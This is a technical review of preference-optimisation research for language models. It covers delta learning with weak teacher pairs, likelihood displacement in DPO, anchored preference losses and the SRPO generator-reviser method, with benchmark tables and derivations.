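The main experiment replaces the preference data used to train Tülu 3, a leading open model of 2024. The original recipe uses large models to write the answers and GPT-4o to score them, and the scoring alone costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. When they checked these labels against GPT-4o's judgments, 80.5% matched.

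| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several large models | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The lead of 0.4 points over the original data means little, because Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds for their best setup (as the Tülu 3 developers had done). Even a tie would be surprising, because GPT-4o rated the original chosen answers 4.44 out of 5 on average and the 3B model's answers only 3.98, on a scale that starts at 1.

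Calling Qwen 3B "weak" needs some qualification, because its average score was slightly higher than that of the model it taught. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 against the student's 31.2. The student later rose to 42.6, still below its teacher. About a third of the student's total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

Other results are better evidence for delta learning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Qwen 3B scored 64.0, while the student scored 71.3 before DPO and 78.6 after. The 1.5B model scored more than 11 points below the student on average but still improved it by 2.1 points.

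Chosen answers that are better than the rejected ones on average can still be worse in an important respect. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering harmful requests) than Qwen 1.5B, and training with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones cut the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also reduced the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably explain part of the drop.

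### Where the gains level off

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for every pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. They measured the quality gap between the models in each pair by having GPT-4o score a sample of each model's answers on a 5-point scale. Wider gaps gave better results up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off.

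The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, mainly when it was low. Answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, helped less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers would predict. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the student, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it improved steadily with their quality. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

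Two datasets made the student worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as chosen, and one used the 32B model's answers as rejected while the other used the 14B model's. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the student to avoid both kinds of answer, even though both were much better than its own.

### Why two poor teachers can help

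Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that assigns an input $x$ to one of two classes by the sign of $\langle\theta, x\rangle$. A perfect model $\theta^*$ gives the true classes, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. Two teachers classify the same inputs, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label.

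When the teachers agree, the push towards one label and the push away from the other cancel. The student therefore learns only from disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, its update points in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. The part of this update that points towards $\theta^*$ equals the difference between the two teachers' cosines with $\theta^*$. For teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, the cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so this part is 0.28. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however bad both of them are.

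The rest of the update comes from the teachers' mistakes, and it does the most harm when those mistakes reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated mistakes are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a short period of training improves the student before the noise builds up. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

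The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. In this example, even with exact gradients and completely unrelated mistakes, the student improves from 80% to only about 80.2% at the best stopping point, then gets worse with more training. The proof shows how a student can learn from teachers worse than itself, but it doesn't explain gains as large as those in the Tülu experiment. Language models trained on much the same web text are also likely to share many of their mistakes.

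### Raising the quality of the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt from a mixture of models, and ranked them from best to worst with a separate reward model. On 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they first kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen one:

| Chosen answer | Its mean reward score | Gap to the rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
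|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 80.4 |

Better chosen answers clearly raised the AlpacaEval win rate, but they also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Training with low-ranked answers as the chosen ones also doubled the untrained model's win rate, which fits delta learning rather well.

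Pan and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the effect of better chosen answers from that of a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers. Better chosen answers raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap was held at about 3.5, and from 21.3 to 28.4 when it was about 1.4. They then kept the chosen answers identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. The effect was somewhat larger when the best answers were the chosen ones, with a win rate of 33.6 for high-ranked rejected answers and 36.5 for the worst.

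Pan and colleagues say performance rises on every benchmark as the chosen answers improve, which overstates their results. GSM8K scores changed by less than two points across the four tiers and dipped in the middle. Every DPO model trained on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2 scored lower on IFEval than the model without DPO training.

They also tested their theoretical result that DPO with fixed chosen answers and freshly sampled rejected ones is nearly equivalent to SFT. Using the best UltraFeedback answers, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and SFT reached 35.8%. Imitating the best answers therefore produces most of the gain on AlpacaEval.

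Mixing in some on-policy data helped when the existing data was good. For 10% or 20% of prompts, the untrained model wrote eight answers and the reward model picked the best. This answer replaced the existing chosen one if it scored higher, and otherwise became the rejected one. With high-quality data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points. With lower-quality data, Pan and colleagues report a rise from 25.8 to 27.7 at 10%. However, the 25.8 appears to be the low tier's score, while the mixed data used medium-tier chosen answers. The medium tier scored 26.7 without mixing, so the gain over it is only one point.

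### Reconciling the two studies

| | Geng and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | One fixed pair of models per dataset | Many models, sorted prompt by prompt |
| Quality scale | GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 | Reward-model scores from about −25 to 21 |
| Chosen answers compared with the student's | From much weaker to much stronger | Not reported |
| How the gap varies | Different sizes of model write the answers | Different rejected answers for the same prompts |
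| Main measure | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Training settings | Tuned for each dataset | The same for every dataset |

The results on the quality gap are compatible. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point. If most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past that point, that would explain why widening them further made little difference. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no known conversion between the two quality scales.

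Both studies also suggest that the quality of the chosen completion matters when it is low. In the Tülu experiment, replacing the 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs with 3B-over-1.5B pairs raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.8 to 36.1, a larger gain than any Pan and colleagues saw between tiers.

The results conflict for chosen answers that are already as good as the student's. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from improving these further, whereas Pan and colleagues' win rates kept rising up to the best tier. The choice of benchmark explains only part of this difference. AlpacaEval scores do move much more than scores on mathematics or knowledge, but even on AlpacaEval, the 3B model's answers did slightly better than the original Tülu 3 data (36.1 against 32.8), although GPT-4o had rated them lower.

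Sorting by reward score may explain some of the rest. Pan and colleagues' best tier contains the answer that the reward model scored highest for each prompt, and AlpacaEval's judge may well rate the same qualities highly. A larger Qwen model writes better answers on average, but nobody selected the best answer for each prompt.

A developer with a limited budget could reasonably conclude from both papers that the chosen answers should be at least about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. Once they are, making the rejected answers even worse is mostly wasted effort. Paying for much better chosen answers may be worthwhile for open-ended chat, but the case for it is weaker for other tasks.

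### Why DPO can make both answers less likely

A good chosen answer is less useful if training makes the model less likely to write it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss goes down as intended, but the probability of the chosen answers also goes down.

Since the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, it can easily be reduced by making an already unlikely rejected answer even less likely. Cutting that answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss as much as raising the chosen answer's probability from 10% to 100%, since each changes a log-probability by 2.3. *Rethinking DPO* therefore proposes replacing the model's probability for the rejected answer in the loss with a mixture of that probability and the reference policy's. Pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero then does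 little more to reduce the loss. In an analysis of a single pair, an equal mixture keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling below half its starting value.

Razin and colleagues explain where the lost probability goes. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and gives each possible next token a logit by multiplying this vector with the token's own vector $W$. If the chosen and rejected answers are single tokens, $y_w$ and $y_l$, and training adjusts only the hidden vector, then the logit of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

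$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

Training therefore promotes the features that distinguish the chosen token from the rejected one, not the features they share. Suppose the chosen token is "No", the rejected token is "Never", and token vectors have just two features, negation and friendliness. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1), so the two differ only in friendliness. Training then promotes "Yes" the most, because it is the friendliest of the three tokens.

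| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 0 | 30% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | −3 | 0.1% |
| Yes | 10% | +3 | 70% |

"No" has pulled far ahead of "Never", so the loss has improved, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

Something like this happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained small models on single prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". IPO produced similar results, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

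For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. A higher CHES score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and such pairs cause more displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

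Displacement may also explain why the 72B-over-32B pairs failed. Both answers in each pair were good and close in quality, so the model may have represented them similarly. Geng and colleagues cite displacement as a possible cause but did not measure how similar the paired answers were.

### Choosing whether the chosen answer should rise or fall

The losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to control the direction of change are called anchored preference optimisation (APO). Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, as in DPO. The two main versions of the loss are

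$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero suits data in which the chosen answers are better than the model's own. The first term of its loss improves only if the chosen answer becomes more likely, and the second only if the rejected answer becomes less likely. Its loss is therefore less likely than DPO's to improve when both answers become less likely.

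APO-down suits cases where the chosen answer is worse than the model's own. One term of its loss lowers the probability of the chosen answer, while the other raises it and lowers that of the rejected answer. At the start of training, the two effects on the chosen answer cancel, so only the rejected answer becomes less likely. As the margin between the answers grows, the second term's effect weakens, and the chosen answer becomes less likely too.

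D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. They saved 18 checkpoints in each training run. The average changes in score, in percentage points, were:

| Chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| The better of two samples from the model itself | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
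| The model's own answers, improved by GPT-4 Turbo (CLAIR) | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |

The first and last rows match the theory well, and choosing the wrong direction gave clearly worse scores. The middle row is ambiguous, since APO-zero had the better single checkpoint (+4.65 against +3.65) but the worse average. Scores varied by one or two points between checkpoints, so the small differences are not very informative. On a fourth dataset, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen answer from scratch, SFT beat DPO and both versions of APO.

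On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and more like APO-down later. This may be why DPO can learn from weak chosen answers, since it doesn't keep pushing the model to imitate them. The pattern also suggests that APO-zero might get better results from the 72B-over-32B pairs, but Geng and colleagues tested only DPO and SimPO, a similar method with no reference policy.

### Delta learning in open models

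Developers of open models have adopted the idea that the gap between chosen and rejected answers matters, though they don't necessarily use weak chosen answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its family of open models, applies delta learning to a model that reasons at length before answering. More SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made this model worse, which suggests it had little left to gain from imitation. The developers then built preference pairs with clear differences in capability, and DPO on these pairs improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks.

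The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on the Olmo 3 pairs, which contrast reasoning by Qwen3 32B with reasoning by the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Instella-MoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary model. The developers suspected that the drop came from the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks, whose settings were meant for the higher learning rates of earlier training. Once they switched these mechanisms off, DPO made answers more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning.

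*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to delta learning. The researchers took a preference dataset made with many models and a judge, and regenerated its answers with single pairs of models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs. Six other models also did worse when trained on answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B than on the original data.

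Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models differs in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can then pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, you can pick out the chosen answer 75% of the time from bullet points alone. DPO can then reduce its loss by training the model to write more bullet points, and collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't help. The model that turned nearly every word into a bold heading is an extreme example of DPO amplifying a consistent difference in style.

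It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues avoided this problem. Their recipe also matched the original preference data (55.0 against 54.8) for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger relative of the model that Curci and colleagues trained. The studies differed in the size of the student, the choice of teachers and the amount of tuning. Curci and colleagues recovered part of the loss for most of their models by drawing answers from more than two generators, still without a judge.

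## How can a model learn to revise from ordinary preference pairs?

SRPO (Choi et al.) puts one answer from a preference pair into the prompt as a draft, and trains the model to be more likely to revise it into the better answer and less likely to revise it into the worse one. The same training also shapes how the model writes its first draft. The method doesn't need human-written corrections, a reward model or fresh samples.

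### Why not imitate corrections?

The simplest way to train a reviser is SFT on triples of a prompt $x$, a draft $y$ and a corrected draft $y^*$. For the sky prompt, the draft might say that the sky reflects the sea, and the correction might replace that sentence and keep the rest. Training raises the probability of $y^*$ given $x$ and $y$.

Choi and colleagues see two difficulties. The first is cost, since standard SFT datasets don't contain triples and somebody has to write the corrections. A company can pay for this. At Cohere, where Choi and colleagues developed SRPO, annotators rated two completions and then rewrote the better one unless it already had the top rating, according to *Command A* (2025), the company's report on one of its models. But rewriting a completion takes longer than just choosing the better of two.

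The other difficulty is that the model can ignore the draft. If the prompt alone is enough to predict the correction, the SFT loss can fall without the model learning anything about how drafts go wrong. The model may also overfit to one kind of edit.

Preference pairs are plentiful, but the chosen answer is normally a separate attempt at the prompt, not a correction of the rejected one, and the two may share no sentences. A model trained on such pairs learns which answers beat a given draft, and it may well write a new answer instead of editing the draft.

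### A game between a generator and a reviser

SRPO has two policies. The generator $\pi(y|x)$ writes a draft. The revision policy $\pi_\dagger(y'|y,x)$, or reviser for short, receives the prompt and the draft and writes a revision $y'$. (Choi and colleagues call it the self-improvement policy.) If $p(y' \succ y|x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the revision to the draft, the objective is

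$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi_\dagger}\Big[p(y'\succ y|x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The reviser maximises the chance that its revision beats the draft, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The generator minimises what the reviser can still gain, so its own drift penalty is added rather than subtracted. Both penalties use the same frozen model as the reference policy, but for the reviser's penalty that model also sees the draft.

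A reviser can always return the draft unchanged, which counts as a tie and scores ½. Ignoring the penalties, the generator's best draft is therefore an answer that no other answer beats more than half the time, if one exists.

Problems of this kind usually require training two players against each other, which can be unstable. Choi and colleagues instead solve both halves of the problem exactly, much as DPO solves the objective it shares with PPO.

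### Solving for the reviser

For a fixed draft, the reviser's problem has the same form as the reward-minus-penalty objective of PPO and DPO, with the probability of beating the draft in place of the reward. The solution has the same form too (leaving out the prompt $x$ from here on):

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y'|y) = \frac{1}{Z^*(y)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y'\succ y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the draft is the dry lecture about the sky, the friendly paragraph is the only alternative, and 73% of people prefer the paragraph. If the reference policy would write each half the time, the best reviser replaces the lecture with the paragraph 91% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 56% with $\beta = 1$.

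The normaliser $Z^*(y)$ is again a sum over every possible text, so it has to go. DPO cancels its normaliser by comparing two answers to the same prompt. SRPO compares the revision with an exact copy of the draft, for which $p(y\succ y) = \tfrac12$. Write $h(y'|y)$ for the reviser's log-ratio, $\log\frac{\pi_\dagger(y'|y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y)}$. Taking logarithms of the solution for a revision $y'$ and for the copy $y$, then subtracting, gives

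$$p(y'\succ y) = \tfrac12 + \beta\,\big[h^*(y'|y) - h^*(y|y)\big]$$

In the example, the two log-ratios differ by 2.3, and multiplying this by 0.1 and adding ½ recovers the 73%. The best SRPO reviser contains an implicit preference model, which takes two answers and gives the probability that one beats the other, whereas a DPO policy contains an implicit reward model, which scores one answer at a time. The equation holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones, because deriving it does not require answers to have scores.

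### Solving for the generator

With the best reviser in place, the reviser's side of the objective is worth exactly $\beta \log Z^*(y)$ for each draft $y$. A large $Z^*(y)$ means that the draft leaves plenty of room for improvement. The generator minimises the average of this quantity plus its own penalty, and the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z^*(y)}$$

The generator thus starts from the reference policy and moves away from answers that are easy to beat. In the sky example, $Z^*$ is about ten times larger for the lecture than for the paragraph. If the reference policy wrote each answer half the time, the best generator with $\beta = 0.1$ would write the paragraph 91% of the time.

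The last step removes $Z^*$ from this result as well. Write $g(y)$ for the generator's log-ratio, $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. The generator's solution means that $\log Z^*(y)$ equals $-g^*(y)$ plus a constant. Putting this into the reviser's solution gives, for some constant $c$,

$$\frac{p(y'\succ y)}{\beta} = h^*(y'|y) - g^*(y) + c$$

The same equation holds with draft and revision swapped. Subtracting one from the other removes $c$, and since the two preference probabilities add up to one,

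$$p(y'\succ y) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[h^*(y'|y) + g^*(y') - h^*(y|y') - g^*(y)\big]$$

(The paper's main theorem prints the two $g$ terms with their signs swapped. The loss that Choi and colleagues derive for training has them right.)

### Two squared losses on ordinary pairs

Both equations hold at the optimum, so SRPO turns each into a squared error and trains the policies to satisfy them. Nobody knows $p(y'\succ y)$ for a real pair, but a label of 1 or 0 can stand in for it. A squared error is smallest at the average of its targets, so if 73 labels in 100 favour the paragraph, the best fit is 0.73. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the losses are

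$$\hat L_\dagger = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac12 - \beta[h(y_w|y_l) - h(y_l|y_l)]\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac12 - \beta[h(y_w|y_w) - h(y_l|y_w)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\hat L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1 - \beta[h(y_w|y_l) + g(y_w) - h(y_l|y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The reviser's loss $\hat L_\dagger$ is the IPO loss computed twice, once with the rejected answer in the prompt as a draft and once with the chosen answer there. The first copy trains the model to improve a poor draft, and the second trains it to keep a good draft rather than make it worse. SRPO minimises $(1-\alpha)\hat L + \alpha\hat L_\dagger$, where the joint loss $\hat L$ also involves the generator and $\alpha$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1.

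In practice a single language model plays both parts. It is the generator when the prompt contains only the task and the reviser when the prompt also contains a draft. Each pair therefore requires six log-ratios, compared with two for DPO. Suppose that partway through training they are:

| Answer scored | Draft in the prompt | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph (chosen) | none | +2 |
| Lecture (rejected) | none | −1 |
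| Paragraph | lecture | +2 |
| Lecture | lecture | −1 |
| Paragraph | paragraph | +1 |
| Lecture | paragraph | −1 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the reviser's loss is $(0.5-0.3)^2 + (0.5-0.2)^2 = 0.13$ and the joint loss is $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the total is 0.145, down from 0.75 at the start of training, when every log-ratio was zero.

The algorithm is ordinary supervised training. It starts from the reference policy, and each step computes the loss on a batch of labelled pairs and updates the weights, with no sampling. The revision prompt that Choi and colleagues use for summaries adds the draft under the heading "EXAMPLE SUMMARY" and repeats the instruction to write a summary. It doesn't include an instruction to improve the draft, so the model has to learn from the pairs how to use the example. Once trained, the model writes a draft and then revises it using the revision prompt,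 as many times as the user likes. Cohere chose an SRPO-trained checkpoint for the final instruction-following version of its Command A model, after also trying DPO, IPO and SLiC.

### Three answers and two datasets

Choi and colleagues claim that SRPO's solution, unlike those of DPO and IPO, doesn't depend on the behaviour policy, meaning whatever produced the answers in the dataset. They illustrate this with three possible answers and no prompt. Each entry is the probability that the answer in that row beats the answer in that column:

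| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

C is the best answer in the sense that most people prefer it to either alternative. A's strength is that people almost always prefer it to B.

IPO ranks answers by their average probability of beating an answer from the behaviour policy. If the dataset contains all three answers equally often, the averages are 0.597 for A, 0.253 for B and 0.650 for C, so C ranks first. If 70% of the answers are B and 15% each are A and C, the averages become 0.813, 0.389 and 0.705, and A ranks first. People's preferences haven't changed, but A is now compared more often with B, the answer it is most likely to beat.

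SRPO's solution contains no such average. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the exact optimum of each method is:

| Method | Uniform data: A, B, C | Mostly B: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.36, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.39, 0.26, 0.35 |
| DPO | 0.40, 0.07, 0.53 | 0.63, 0.06, 0.31 |
| SRPO | 0.36, 0.26, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.26, 0.39 |

Choi and colleagues trained all three methods on 10,000 sampled pairs from each distribution and found the same winners. The leads for IPO and SRPO are small because $\beta = 1$ is a heavy penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model trained with SRPO on either dataset would write C 87% of the time, while one trained with IPO would write C 62% of the time after training on the first dataset and A 74% of the time after training on the second.

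In the same example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the best reviser turns B into A 91% of the time, because A beats B more reliably than C does. It turns A into C 88% of the time and keeps C 82% of the time. Bad drafts therefore typically need two revisions to become the best answer, which gives some support for revising repeatedly.

The reviser's output depends heavily on the draft here because no set of scores fits these preferences. If every answer had a single score, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the revision most likely to beat any draft would be the highest-scoring answer. With a small enough $\beta$, the best reviser could then ignore the draft, which is Choi and colleagues' objection to SFT on triples. The revision would still depend on the draft to some extent, because the reference policy in the penalty is also conditioned on the draft and because a real network may find a good answer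 more easily with a draft to work from.

### What DPO finds when scores don't fit

To show that DPO depends on the behaviour policy, Choi and colleagues use a formula from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which covers IPO and DPO together:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]\Big)$$

$\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged in IPO and converts it to log-odds in DPO. The DPO version is correct only if preferences fit Bradley-Terry, and in this example they don't. The log-odds are about 4.6 for A over B and 0.85 for C over A. Under Bradley-Terry these would add, so C would beat B with log-odds of about 5.4, or 99.6% of the time, but the table has 75%.

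The formula therefore gives the wrong winner. On uniform data the average log-odds are 1.25 for A, −1.90 for B and 0.65 for C, so the formula predicts that DPO would favour A, but in the experiment DPO favoured C. DPO finds the best Bradley-Terry fit to the pairs in the dataset, and the DPO row in the table above comes from that fit. The conclusion still holds, because the top answer still changes when B dominates the data.

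When preferences do fit Bradley-Terry, the fit gives the same scores whichever pairs it uses, provided there are enough of them, so DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the behaviour policy either. IPO's optimum generally still does. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether fitting Bradley-Terry recovers the true preferences when they don't follow the model.

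Reward models have the same problem. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model scores an answer by implicitly comparing it with the other answers in its training data, so the scores shift when those answers change. A preference model receives both answers as input, so it doesn't depend directly on how often each answer appears. The same is true of SRPO's reviser, because it contains a preference model.

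### How independent is SRPO of its data?

The proof of independence assumes that the dataset covers every pair of answers. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a cycle in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset never compares A with C, a reward model fitted to it ranks A first and C last. Leaving out a different pair can put B or C first instead.

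SRPO's reviser has the same problem. Suppose it starts from a uniform reference policy, with a separate adjustable logit for each combination of draft and revision. When A is the draft, the only evidence is that B beats it a third of the time. Training lowers the logit for revising to B, raises the one for keeping A and leaves the one for revising to C unchanged. The reviser's implicit preference model then gives C a 42% chance of beating A, when the true figure is 67%.

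Real datasets contain only a handful of comparisons per prompt, so almost every possible pair of answers is missing. How the reviser handles a new draft therefore depends on how the network generalises from other prompts, which in turn depends on the answers the behaviour policy supplied.

Independence also requires a model that can fit every pair exactly. Otherwise, the model will make smaller errors on common pairs than on rare ones. Even in the toy example, only about 450 of the 10,000 pairs from the skewed dataset compare A with C. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that finite data made SRPO's results differ slightly between the two datasets.

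The data can also affect SRPO through the reference policy, which sets the weight of each possible revision in $Z^*(y)$. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on answers from the same source as the preference pairs. Suppose that it too writes B 70% of the time and A and C 15% each. With $\beta = 1$, SRPO's generator writes A 20% of the time and C 18%, so A is more likely than C, as it is under IPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, the generator writes C 81% of the time, which removes the problem.

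The claim that SRPO is "completely robust" to the behaviour policy is therefore too strong. SRPO removes the dependence that comes from averaging over opponents, for any kind of preference, but the dependence that comes from limited data remains.

### Why the mixing weight matters

According to Choi and colleagues' theorem, minimising the combined loss solves the original objective for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, but this does not hold at $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$.

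With $\alpha = 0$, only the joint loss remains. It gives one equation for each pair of different answers, so three answers give three equations. The generator has two free probabilities (the third follows from the other two) and the reviser has two for each of the three drafts, which makes eight unknowns. The true solution satisfies the equations, but so do many others. In fact any generator that gives every answer some probability can reach the minimum with a suitable reviser. Here is a reviser, with $\beta = 1$, that does so for a generator that writes B, the worst answer, 90% of the time:

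| Draft | Revises to A | Revises to B | Revises to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 1% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 1% | 69% |

The ambiguity comes from the loss, not the objective. Pásztor and colleagues prove that a game of this form has exactly one solution when both penalties are positive and the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability. Yet Choi and colleagues set $\alpha = 0$ in the three-answer experiment. SRPO still ranked C first on both datasets, presumably because training starts at the reference policy and tends to stop at a nearby minimum. The experiment therefore partly tests the starting point and the optimiser.

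With $\alpha = 1$, the reviser's loss gives six equations for the reviser's six unknowns, so full data determine the reviser completely. The generator doesn't appear in the loss. Its behaviour changes only because it shares weights with the reviser, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the change will be an improvement.

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 works in principle, because the reviser's loss determines the reviser and the joint loss then determines the generator. But in Choi and colleagues' summarisation tests, $\alpha = 1$ came close to the best results while $\alpha = 0$ did not. SRPO's benefit in those tests therefore seems to come mostly from training on prompts that contain drafts, and less from the min-max solution for the generator.

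### What changes when the opponent can't see the draft

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, also trains a policy against an opponent, but the opponent is an ordinary policy $\pi'$ that writes its answer without seeing the other one:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; p(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $p(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the usual KL penalties make the equilibrium unique, because they make the objective strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other. Choi and colleagues note that replacing SRPO's reviser with an ordinary policy gives this optimisation problem.

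The difference matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Without penalties, the Nash policy writes A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, because an opponent could exploit any other mixture. A generator facing a reviser gains nothing from randomising, because the reviser is given the answer before it responds. The generator always writes A, because the reviser's best reply beats A only 60% of the time, compared with 70% for B or C.

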